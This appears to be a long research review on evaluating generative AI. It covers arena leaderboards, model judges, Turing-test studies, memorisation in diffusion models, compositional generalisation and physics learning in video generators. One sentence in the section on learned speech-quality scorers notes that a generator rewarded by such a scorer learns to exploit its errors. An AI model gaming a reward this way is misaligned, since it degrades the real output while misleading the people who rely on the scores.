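Arena's voters prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so its default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that strategic voters can manipulate any leaderboard that relies on Bradley-Terry, even if its owners run it fairly. Critics have also accused Arena of favouring some developers through private testing before release and uneven sampling, though the extent is disputed.

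### Models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often give a language model a prompt and two answers and ask which answer is better. According to research summarised by Bakshi and colleagues, strong models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but the models favour answers in particular positions and of particular lengths. Researchers can easily remove the position bias by showing the model each pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to remove because the extra information in a longer answer sometimes makes it better.

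Networks trained to predict listeners' ratings can score speech automatically. Cooper and colleagues insist that papers label these scores as predictions, since no listener gave them, and warn that the networks may fail on speech unlike their training data. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) excluded one such network from its tests of Pashto speech because it had been trained mainly on English and Japanese listening tests. Because these networks also learn from examples, their scores are least reliable on new kinds of output. The risk grows when developers use the scores as rewards in training, since the generator then learns to exploit the scoring network's errors.

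### When raters disagree

Suppose half the voters prefer model A to model B 90% of the time because they like its short answers, and the other half prefer B just as strongly. A wins 50% of the votes, so the two models get the same rating, as if nobody could tell them apart. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) argues against using a single ranking when voters' preferences differ. Separate rankings for each language or type of task help only if people within each group want similar things.

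Disagreement among raters also limits how often any judge can match them. If each rater independently picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, two raters agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the pairs. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would match an individual rater 90% of the time, and no judge could do better. A model judge that matched raters 85% of the time would therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, but would still sometimes pick the less popular answer. Collecting more votes identifies the popular answer more reliably but does not raise the 90% limit.

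### Can people tell the difference?

In a blind test, judges decide whether an output came from a machine or from the real world, instead of rating its quality. This question is simpler and has a right answer.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed people 20 images at a time from a set of 120 that mixed photographs from the web with Midjourney images. In 233 sessions, 165 users were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. But Pavão had chosen difficult cases, so the figure doesn't apply to the average generated image.

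In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people correctly judged whether an image was real or generated for 69% of everyday scenes and 60% of more specialised ones. They recognised about 80% of the real photographs of either kind, but only 58% of the generated everyday images and 40% of the generated specialised ones. When in doubt, they evidently tended to answer "real". Practice also helped, as seeing a few labelled examples beforehand raised the share of generated images they detected from 42% to 56%.

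In the *MultiVox* ratings, experts heard a large difference between actors' voices and machine-generated ones. But *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance at telling machine-generated images, audio and text from human-made ones.

The standard test of conversation comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. They ran the test on two separate groups and registered their plans in advance. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time when the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

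A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%, so its conversations must have differed from the human ones in ways that judges noticed but mistook for signs of humanity.

A Finnish version, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), predicted that judges would beat chance because the model would have to imitate a smaller language and culture. In 36 games, 47% of the judges' final verdicts were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy when they did decide could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

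*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such short conversations are a very simple version of the test and that people do badly at it. A longer test with expert questioners might give a different result, but a short one is closer to how people encounter machines online.

Being indistinguishable from the examples is different from being good. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4o passed as human 21% of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed 23% of the time, though hardly anyone would choose ELIZA to answer a question.

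Speech research has reached a similar conclusion. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) compared synthetic voices and human actors on the same scales for how human they sounded and which voice people preferred in the conversation, and found that the two diverged. *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (2026) found that the link between sounding human and sounding appropriate varies by application, and recommends asking listeners whether a voice "sounds right".

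### Tasks with a hidden rule

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by inventing a task, as Sethi and colleagues did with their circles. They train the network on examples alone, then score its outputs using a rule it was never given.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this for text with invented grammars. A grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with two or three others. In one grammar, a 7 can become 2 2 1 or 3 2 2. After six rounds, only the digits 1, 2 and 3 remain, in strings up to 729 digits long. The hardest grammar in the main series probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, but a random string has almost no chance of being valid. Even someone who has the rules may need half an hour with pen and paper to check a string.

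The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next digit and then had them write new strings or complete the beginnings of unseen ones. Most of the resulting strings followed the grammar perfectly. To check that the models had not merely learned a few valid strings, they estimated the variety of the output in bits. For the hardest grammar, the true figure was 268 bits and the best model's was 269. The original GPT-2 design was less accurate on the harder grammars than designs that represent the distance between digits, although all learned from the same kind of examples.

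*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result with pictures. The training images, 32 pixels square, showed a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The sun and shadow were always on opposite sides of the pole, and the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow always lay on a straight line. A program found the three objects by colour and measured their positions in 2,000 generated pictures. About 30% lacked an object or were otherwise invalid. Of the rest, all but one had the sun and shadow on opposite sides, but only 10 had the proportions required by the straight line to within 1%.

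That tolerance is strict, since an error of one pixel is already 10% of a shadow 10 pixels long. A fairer comparison uses how well the measurements fit the rule overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The training images scored close to 1 and the generated ones 0.85. Larger training sets, sharper images and other network designs didn't remove the problem.

Han and colleagues also show mathematically that a generator can have a low FID and still break such a rule. Checking the rule finds errors that a distance between feature statistics can miss, but it covers only the properties its designers wrote down, so a picture with a correctly placed shadow and an ugly sky would pass.

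## Why do generators produce new outputs instead of copying their examples?

Working image generators mostly produce new pictures, although a diffusion model that completely minimised its training loss would only copy its examples. Working generators must therefore miss this minimum in a way that produces convincing pictures rather than noise. Researchers have proposed that the networks are too small to store their examples, that training ends before copying begins, or that their design makes other solutions more likely.

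### Why the lowest loss means copying

Take the black (−1) and white (+1) one-pixel pictures again, this time as the entire training set. If adding noise of strength σ to one of them gives the value y, the perfect denoiser's weighted average of the two is

D(y) = (w₊ − w₋) / (w₊ + w₋) = tanh(y/σ²)

where w₊ = exp(−(y − 1)²/2σ²) is the weight of white and w₋ = exp(−(y + 1)²/2σ²) is the weight of black. The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shape. At y = 0.5 and σ = 1, white is 2.7 times as likely as black, and the denoiser returns 0.46. At σ = 0.3, white is about 67,000 times as likely, and the denoiser returns almost exactly 1.

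*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes how this leads to copying. The closer a half-finished picture gets to one training example, the more likely it is to have come from that example, and the more strongly the denoiser pulls it towards that example. In the example with two points, generation always ends at −1 or +1, and with a million training photographs it ends at one of them.

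Suppose the source of the two pictures produces every shade of grey equally often, and the training set happens to contain the two extremes. The right denoiser for that source returns about 0.47 at y = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, so the pixel can stay grey. But this denoiser has a higher training loss than the copying denoiser. If a white pixel still has the value 1 after the noise, it returns 0.76, because the original could have been light grey, while the copying denoiser returns 1. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the score of the true distribution generally does not minimise the training loss. For data that form well-separated clusters, the difference in loss remains substantial unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

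A network that classifies photographs can fit every training label and still do well on new photographs, because the labels only constrain its output on the training images and inductive bias determines the rest. The diffusion loss, however, specifies the right output for every possible input, because adding noise to a training image can produce any picture.

Next-token prediction lies between these cases. Since most long passages occur only once in the training data, a model minimises its training loss by predicting their continuations with certainty. Without a prompt, such a model could only reproduce its training texts. But the training loss does not determine how the model continues a prompt that is not in the data.

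### Novelty and fidelity

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) split a generator's generalisation into two properties. *Novelty* is the degree to which its outputs are not copies of training examples, and *fidelity* is how closely they match the true distribution of good outputs. Marion and Wu speak of generalisation only when a model has both. This excludes a generator of pure noise, which has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and a program that copies its examples, which has high fidelity but no novelty.

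Measuring novelty requires a definition of a copy. A common test is to divide the distance between a generated image and the nearest training image by the distance to the second nearest, and to count the image as a copy if the ratio is below one third. The test uses a ratio because a plain grey picture is fairly close to many photographs without being a copy of any.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained separate networks on non-overlapping sets of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, then generated images from the same starting noise. With up to 100 faces per set, each network reproduced its own training pictures. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training pictures. With 100,000, two networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't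 resemble the pictures in either set.

The networks must have learned these faces from regularities that the two training sets share. Their agreement doesn't prove that the faces match the training distribution, since both networks could be biased in the same way, though the faces looked good. Both sets came from the same source, so the experiment shows that the networks can produce new samples from that distribution but leaves open whether they can handle requests outside it.

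### Is the network too small to copy?

The copying denoiser has one steep step between black and white when there are two examples, and 999 steps when there are a thousand different shades. A network needs enough parameters to represent every step. *Provable Separations* concludes that a network implementing the copying denoiser has to grow with the number of examples, while a much smaller network can represent the score of a smooth distribution.

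Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used this idea to predict when copying starts. Their artificial data come from K round clusters, and their model can place M clusters. The model can represent the source exactly if M equals K, and it can put one cluster on each training example if M equals the number of examples. For values of M in between, they compared the training loss of the true source with that of a model that stores M of the examples. They predicted that a trained model would start copying once storing examples gave the lower loss, and in their experiments this crossover closely matched the model size at which copying took over.

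Much larger networks also produce new images, which limited capacity cannot explain. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained networks with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10. Even the largest set contains only 50 million colour values, so the network had about ten parameters for each value. Every network went through a period of producing new images before it began to copy. At the end of that period, the network trained on 16,384 pictures had an FID of 5.4 and made no copies. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest set and 100% for smaller ones.

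### Copying takes longer to learn

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured how long a model can train after its image quality levels off before it starts copying its examples. They trained a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions, on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces there were. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per face, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. These figures suggest that with fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before image quality levelled off. Doubling the network's width halved the number of steps needed to reach each point.

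Favero and colleagues independently found the same proportionality in several image models and in a text model that learns to fill in hidden characters. They trained the text model on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and it again improved on unseen text before it began to reproduce training passages.

Copying may begin later with larger training sets because each picture comes up less often. Both groups tested this by using the whole training set at every step, so that each picture came up equally often whatever the size of the set. Copying still began later for larger sets. Marion and Wu's results, however, suggest that repetition does matter. With batches of 16 to 128 pictures, copying began after about the same number of passes through the training set, whatever the batch size. The experiments used different training algorithms, so it remains unclear how much repetition matters.

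Favero and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function a network must learn in order to copy. At low noise, the perfect denoiser changes abruptly between training examples. In the two-pixel example, its slope halfway between black and white is 1/σ², which is 1 at σ = 1 but 10,000 at σ = 0.01. To copy, a network has to learn abrupt changes like this around every training picture. With n pictures, the changes around each one affect only about 1/n of the loss, so the training signal for them is n times weaker and the network takes about n times as long to learn them. The general shape of the distribution affects the loss on all the pictures, so the time needed to learn it does not depend on n. Favero and colleagues proved a version of this for kernel regression, a simplified model of how networks learn.

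The same researchers, like Allen-Zhu and Li, used an artificial grammar to check whether outputs were good as well as new. Their grammar starts with one of 16 symbols and replaces each symbol with one of four possible pairs, repeating this for three rounds to make a string of eight. Of the more than 4 billion possible strings, 262,144 are valid. Theory predicts that a diffusion model needs about 4,096 examples to learn the rules. The model trained on 256 examples produced valid strings only when it began to copy, but with 16,384 examples, fewer than 15% of its strings broke a rule well before copying began.

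When trained on too few examples from a deeper grammar, the model learned the rules for short stretches but not the rules that connect the whole string. Its strings were new but mostly ungrammatical. Favero and colleagues think the same problem explains the inconsistent faces they got when training on only 2,048 photographs. Two networks trained on separate sets of that size produced closely matching outputs until they began copying their training photographs, so even the flaws in how they modelled faces were similar.

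The *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step changes the network, can also prevent copying. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training cannot settle there. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that at low noise, a large enough learning rate prevents a network from settling arbitrarily close to the copying solution. The proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks, but the paper's experiments suggest the effect extends further.

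The simplest explanation for large systems is that training ends long before copying becomes common. If copying becomes common after 300 training steps per picture, a generator trained on 100 million pictures would reach that point after 30 billion steps. The Qwen team trained its image generator for about 960,000 steps. The figure of 300 comes from a small network trained with a slow algorithm, so the threshold for large systems could be far lower, but it would have to be about 30,000 times lower to be reached in a training run of that length.

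### Building new images from patches

A delay in copying does not explain why the images produced before copying begins are good. Kamb and Ganguli attribute their quality to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first is locality, which means that the change a network makes to a pixel often depends only on the pixels around it. The second is shift-equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

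Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser with these limitations. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with every patch in the training set and moves the pixel's value towards those of the centre pixels in the patches that match best. This is the copying solution applied to patches, so distant parts of the picture can follow different training images, and a patch can end up in a new place.

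The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted denoiser can generate only those two. A denoiser limited to three-by-three-pixel patches can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. An isolated white dot on black breaks this rule, but vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it. If the left and right edges join up, an image 32 pixels wide has almost five million such stripe patterns.

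To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli ran their formula and the trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They set the patch size at each stage of generation by measuring how far from each pixel the trained networks drew information. On four standard sets of small images, the median r² for the best-matching networks was about 0.9 or higher, where 1 means a perfect prediction. The theory also reproduced the networks' errors, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three arms. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs the picture already has.

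The fit is weaker for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory that the network copies its examples. Many of its pictures looked like the predicted patchwork, but with part of it formed into a coherent object. Locality also can't be a strict limit in every convolutional network, because Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets eventually copied whole faces.

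Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe the networks' inductive bias differently. They found that a trained denoiser breaks a noisy image into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas. It keeps the strong patterns and suppresses the weak ones, which are mostly noise. This suits photographs, but the networks still partly used such patterns on artificial images where other patterns would have worked better, so the preference doesn't come from the data alone. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks but reports that transformers do not appear to form such patterns. Qwen-Image-2.0 and other recent systems use transformers, so their success needs at least a partly different explanation.

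### Copying in large models

Large models sometimes copy their training examples. Bonnaire and colleagues report that several studies, including 2023 work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data, showed that Stable Diffusion and DALL·E could reproduce some of their training images.

This is compatible with a long delay before copying becomes common, because the delay can differ between pictures. If an image appears 1,000 times in the training set, its share of the loss is 1,000 times larger, so by Favero and colleagues' argument a network could learn to copy it much sooner. Unusual images are also at risk of being copied. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed a small denoising network and showed that it can store individual examples where data are sparse while learning general statistics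 where they are plentiful. When they trained such a network on five faces, the faces were visible in its parameters. With 10,000 faces, the parameters instead captured features common to many of them. They found a related difference in Stable Diffusion, where copied images strongly activated a few units and new images produced more even activity.

Few training pictures match a detailed prompt, so the data for that prompt can be sparse. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, tested the effect of sparse data by dividing CIFAR-10 into different numbers of classes and training a model on each division. All else equal, models trained with more classes removed noise better from training images than from unseen ones by a wider margin. A text prompt can be far more specific than any of these classes.

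Kaiser and Kollmann also found that a model can favour its training data without reproducing any image, which they call *structural memorisation*. In established diffusion models for CIFAR and ImageNet, the gap in denoising error between training and unseen images grew with longer training and larger networks. The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels. With very strong noise, every prediction approaches the average image, and with very weak noise, the original image is almost visible in the input.

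The researchers then compared the model's predictions partway through generation with the 20 nearest training images and the 20 nearest unseen images of the same class. The predictions were closer to the training images, and the gap widened with training. Their similarity to unseen images did not fall, so training seemed to improve the predictions while also biasing them towards the training images. A test that only counts near-exact copies would miss this bias, although the results don't show how much it affects the finished pictures.

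### What does a generator learn before it starts copying?

Marion and Wu think the long delay before copying begins largely explains why models don't copy widely. They see what a model learns during that delay, and how novelty and fidelity arise together, as the open question. To see how well existing theories answer it, they trained U-Nets with 3 million to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, also varying the batch size and learning rate. Throughout training, they recorded the loss, the share of copies, and the distance from the generated images to both the training set and unseen test images. They measured this distance with FID and the related sliced Wasserstein distance.

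The generated images' distances to the training and test sets stayed almost equal as the models went from making new images to copying, although the distances had been expected to separate. This follows from the triangle inequality, since anything close to one set is also close to the other if the two sets are close together. A good FID on test images is therefore no evidence of novelty. Only the denoising loss on test images revealed the change, by rising relative to the training loss when copying began.

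The distances to the training images fell, rose and fell again, although Marion and Wu had also expected them to fall steadily until copying started. This pattern, called *double descent*, is usually seen in a classifier's error on unseen data. For part of training, the loss was low while the generated distribution was far from the real one. Marion and Wu suspected that the networks were learning coarse structure and fine detail at different speeds, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no meaningful pattern. They didn't see double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may not be general.

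Other results show that the ratio of parameters to examples is not the only factor. More training pictures delayed copying and improved the best fidelity reached before copying began. Larger networks started copying sooner but also reached better fidelity. Smaller batches and higher learning rates improved fidelity too. The theory by Wu and colleagues predicts a benefit from high learning rates, but it describes where training can settle, and the benefit appeared long before training settled.

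Even a full explanation of this early phase would cover only new samples from the training distribution. For generators that take text prompts, Marion and Wu suggest measuring fidelity on prompts the model has never seen.

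## Can image and video generators go beyond the ranges and combinations they were shown?

To test a generator on requests it has never seen, researchers need to know everything in its training data and have a reliable way to mark its outputs. Sethi and colleagues' circle drawings meet both conditions. They are part of the Visual Generative Lab, a set of programs that draw simple objects and let the researchers choose which sizes, positions, angles, numbers, shapes and colours appear in training. For each numerical property, the researchers trained a small diffusion transformer on 10,000 pictures covering part of the range, then requested values inside and outside that part.

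### Beyond the training range

| Property | Training range | Tested outside | Accuracy on trained values | Accuracy between them | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position of a circle | Up to 18 pixels from the centre each way | About 5 or 6 pixels further out | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Angle of an arrow | 45° to 315° | All other whole degrees | 100% | 100% | 68.0% |
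| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100% | – | 52.5% |

A position counted as correct if it was within 2 pixels, an angle if it was within 5 degrees, and a number only if it was exact. The figures are averages over three training runs, or ten for angles.

The 51.5% for size combines success close to the training range with failure further out. In every run, at least half the circles were correct up to radius 24, and fewer than half were correct from radius 27 onwards, where they started to look square. At the small end, the models could draw radius 3 but not radius 1. These limits changed with the training data, so the size of the picture doesn't explain them. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 could draw radii from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 could draw 7 to at least 32.

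The models did more than repeat the nearest size they had seen. A rule that always draws the closest trained radius would score only 7.1% outside the range, and the models came closer to the requested circle than this rule at every outside radius except 1. Some of the results inside the range are less impressive by the same comparison. The trained values are so close together that drawing the nearest one would score about 70% on the radii between trained ones and 100% on the positions and angles.

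For angles, the ten runs used the same pictures and differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of training. Their results were almost identical inside the training range. Outside it, four were right at least 99.9% of the time, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees on average, and three failed near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range, where one of them drew X-shaped blobs. So even with the same architecture and data, the rule a network learned depended on the random seed. The successful runs may also have been helped by receiving the angle as a sine and a cosine. This makes 359° and 0° neighbours, so the missing angles form a gap with training data on both sides, and filling it could be called interpolation.

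Larger datasets didn't help. Sethi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 10,000 to 80,000 while keeping the number of training steps about the same. On a slightly easier set of values outside the training range, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 80.4% for size and fell from 81.2% to 64.2% for angles, but both changes were within the variation between runs. This isn't surprising, since the extra pictures showed the same 16 radii and 271 angles.

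Changes to the model had mixed effects on accuracy outside the training range:

| Change to the standard model | Radius | Position | Angle | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| About 14 times as many parameters | 44.5% | 42.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |
| Requested value adjusts the network's activity instead of entering as a token | 31.0% | 61.5% | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on compressed images instead of pixels | 7.1% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 48.8% |

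Compression may have done badly partly because it left the transformer only 16 tokens per picture instead of 1,024. With 64 tokens, accuracy for size rose to 36.1%. Replacing the transformer with a U-Net raised accuracy for numbers to 79.6% but lowered it for angles to 11.2%, the same score as drawing the nearest trained angle. No change helped with all four properties, and for size and position, accuracy between trained values poorly predicted accuracy outside the trained range.

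How the radius was encoded made a large difference. The standard model multiplies the radius by learned weights, so a larger radius moves the input further in the same direction. When the researchers encoded it with sine waves, as transformers often do for word positions, accuracy outside the range fell to 7.1%. They also stated the radius in a sentence and encoded that with CLIP, a network trained to match texts with images. The model still drew every trained radius correctly, but it scored only 13.3% on radii between the trained ones and 0% outside the range. This was a single run, but it suggests that a network given the radius as text does not represent 12.5 as lying between 12 and 13.

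### New combinations of familiar properties

Generators did better with new combinations than with values outside the ranges they were shown. In one series of tests, each picture showed one of four shapes in one of eight colours, making 32 combinations. The researchers kept the training set at about 15,000 pictures but varied the number of combinations it covered. With 8 combinations and 1,875 pictures of each, 38% of the model's pictures of unseen combinations had both the right shape and the right colour. This rose to 90% with 16 combinations and 100% with 24, even though 24 combinations left only 625 pictures of each. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve the results.

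In further tests with up to eight shapes and 16 colours, the models were always right when the shapes had appeared in an average of at least six colours each. This may be because a model trained on triangles in only two colours can treat "red triangle" as a single thing, while one trained on triangles in six colours can more easily learn shape and colour separately.

Other pairs of properties were harder. Even when the training data included three quarters of the combinations of shape and number, the models drew the right shape in only 10% of the pictures of unseen combinations, mostly because neighbouring objects touched and merged. For unseen combinations of size and shape, they drew the right size in 72.3% of pictures. Sethi and colleagues suggest that these combinations are harder to learn because the same radius covers a different area for a triangle than for a circle.

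A request can also combine a value inside the training range with one outside it. When the position was out of range, accuracy for size fell from almost 100% to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes were in range. Colour was unaffected, and an out-of-range size did not affect accuracy for position. The models had therefore learned some properties separately, but how they handled size depended on the object's position.

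### Why composition sometimes works

Bradley's experiments suggest that composition works when each part of the picture depends only on the relevant part of the request. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on CLEVR, a standard collection of computer-drawn scenes with simple objects such as cubes and spheres. The training pictures contained one to three objects, and the models then had to place more. They had the same basic architecture and training pictures but received the positions in different forms:

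- A model that received a grid with the number of objects in each cell could place up to seven objects.
- A model that received a list of coordinates failed beyond three.
- A model that received a grid with only one object marked, chosen at random, failed beyond two.

These limits are generous, since a model only had to succeed some of the time at each number.

Bradley explains the difference with the score, the gradient that a diffusion model follows to remove noise. Suppose each condition controls its own region of the picture, independently of the others. The probability of the picture is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

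log p(picture) = log p + log p(region 1 | condition 1) + … + log p(region k | condition k)

The score at a pixel is the slope of this sum as that pixel changes, so the terms for other regions drop out. To compute the score at a pixel in region 1, the network needs only the pixels in that region and condition 1. Bradley calls this a *local conditional score*, and proves that a distribution has such scores if and only if it splits into independent regions in this way. A network that has learned these scores performs the same computation around each object whether the picture has three objects or seven.

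The successful model did behave like this at high noise levels, where the picture's layout takes shape. Its score near an object depended mainly on nearby conditions. The failing models' scores either did not depend on the conditions or depended on distant ones. Bradley then changed the network that had failed beyond two objects so that it could use only nearby pixels and conditions. With the same training pictures and labels, it could place nine objects. A version trained only on pictures of single objects could place five. This is good evidence that locality caused the improvement, at least in scenes whose objects hardly affect each other.

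It is less clear whether the explanation extends to text prompts. "Watercolour" affects every pixel, so a picture of a cat in watercolour does not split into a cat region and a watercolour region. Bradley suggests that such concepts may be separate in the network's internal description of the picture, and looked for signs of this in SDXL, a text-to-image model from 2023. The changes that two animals made to the network's internal activity were 1.4 to 1.6 times as similar in direction as those made by an animal and an art style. But the same comparison on the output pixels gave a factor of 1.42, so this is weak evidence for a special internal separation. SDXL also rarely succeeded when a prompt assigned each of three animals a place in the picture. However, Bradley reports that a model trained on a known set of Flickr photographs could draw combinations that were definitely absent from it,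 such as a cow jumping over a candlestick.

### Why adding scores can fail

Researchers can also combine conditions explicitly. Suppose a model has learned pictures of rooms (P₀), rooms with a couch (P₁) and rooms with a painting (P₂). If the couch and the painting don't affect each other, the distribution of rooms with both is

P(x) ∝ P₁(x) · P₂(x) / P₀(x)

and taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

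score = score₁ + score₂ − score₀

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in this method. One, *approximation error*, occurs even if the model has learned every score perfectly. Adding the scores is exact for clean pictures, but generation passes through noisy ones, and combining distributions before adding noise generally gives a different result from combining them afterwards. For example, giving equal weight to two bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 0.1 and 10, should produce a curve with a variance of about 0.2. Adding their scores during a standard form of generation produces a variance of 1.

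*Estimation error* occurs where a model has few examples from which to learn its scores. Soiffer and colleagues illustrate it with three clouds of points on a plane. P₀ is a round cloud with a variance of 1 in each direction. P₁ is stretched horizontally to a variance of 10, and P₂ is stretched vertically to the same variance. Combining the three gives a large round cloud with a variance of 10 in both directions. About a tenth of its points are more than 3.16 units from the centre both horizontally and vertically, compared with only about one in 2,000 points in either stretched cloud. The model therefore has to use its scores in regions where it has hardly any training data.

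To separate the errors, the researchers compared scores learned from 10,000 examples with exact scores calculated from the formulas. They also tried a recent method for correcting the approximation error. It generates many candidates in parallel and keeps or discards them according to how far the sum is from the correct score. In the following test, P₀ had a variance of 1.1 instead of 1, so each stretched cloud differed from it in both directions and the approximation error was no longer zero. The figures are distances from the correct distribution, so lower is better.

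| | Simple addition | Correction with 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Learned scores | 0.85 | 2.83 |

The correction nearly removes the approximation error when the scores are exact, but it makes the result much worse when they are learned, because it also selects candidates according to the errors in the scores. However, the correction also helped with well-learned scores when the combined cloud lay where there were many training points.

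The researchers found a similar pattern in pictures of rooms. In the hardest tests, only 1.7% of the training pictures for each condition showed both objects. Adding the scores for a couch and a painting then sometimes produced both. A couch and a coffee table never appeared together in the samples, and the pictures were badly warped. This fits Bradley's theory, since a couch and a painting usually occupy different parts of a room, while a couch and a coffee table both stand on the floor. The paper shows sample pictures but doesn't report how often each pair worked.

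Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in cases like these, no method of combining scores after ordinary training can work efficiently. They have not proved this, and their calculations cover only simple distributions. If they are right, the solution has to come from the architecture or the training, as it does in the local network that Bradley built.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, report some success at generating unseen combinations without retraining the model. Their method starts from one picture of the unseen combination, finds familiar patterns near it in the model's learned distribution and combines them. On coloured digits and celebrity faces, this worked better than using the nearest trained class. But the task is considerably easier with an example of the desired result than with only the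 combination's name.

### Do video generators learn the laws of motion?

A video generator that had learned the laws of motion could apply them to speeds and objects it had never seen. To test whether generators can do this, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, wrote a simulator in which simple flat shapes move and collide according to classical mechanics. The simulator could supply as much training video as they wanted, along with the correct continuation of every scene.

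Kang and colleagues found that trained video models predicted new videos well if the motion was like that in training. The models failed outside the training distribution, and larger models and datasets did not solve the problem. They followed the closest training example instead of a general law. Colour had the most influence on which example they followed, then size, velocity and shape. By this ordering, a model that had seen only red balls and blue squares would treat a blue ball like a blue square.

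Some models in the Visual Generative Lab also copied the nearest training case. When Sethi and colleagues trained a model on only four arrow angles in varying positions and then asked for an angle outside that range, it nearly always drew the closest trained angle. Single-property models trained on hundreds of angles did much better, so sparse data may partly explain the copying.

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, Li, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) reached a more favourable result with six models that had already learned from large video collections. They trained the models further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling and had to predict how the lamp would swing. The loss measured only how well they reproduced the training videos and included no physical laws. Before this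 training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

The researchers then tested whether the models had learned a detail of pendulum motion. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If θ is the largest angle in radians and T₀ is the period of a very small swing, the period is approximately

T ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ²/16)

A pendulum swing of 60° takes about 7% longer than one of 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, mostly in the 1% of clips with swings beyond 45°. Five of the six models still reproduced it when given two seconds of a real swing. The results changed little when the models were given a misleading swing whose period did not depend on its width, so they were not simply continuing the rhythm of the input.

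The models also went beyond the lengths in their training data. The training pendulums were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long, and the test included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. For three of the models, the swing's timing always matched a length outside the training range, on the correct side. The best model, Alibaba's Wan, had a median length error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest trained lengths were 14% to 17% away. This contradicts the idea that video models always imitate the nearest case.

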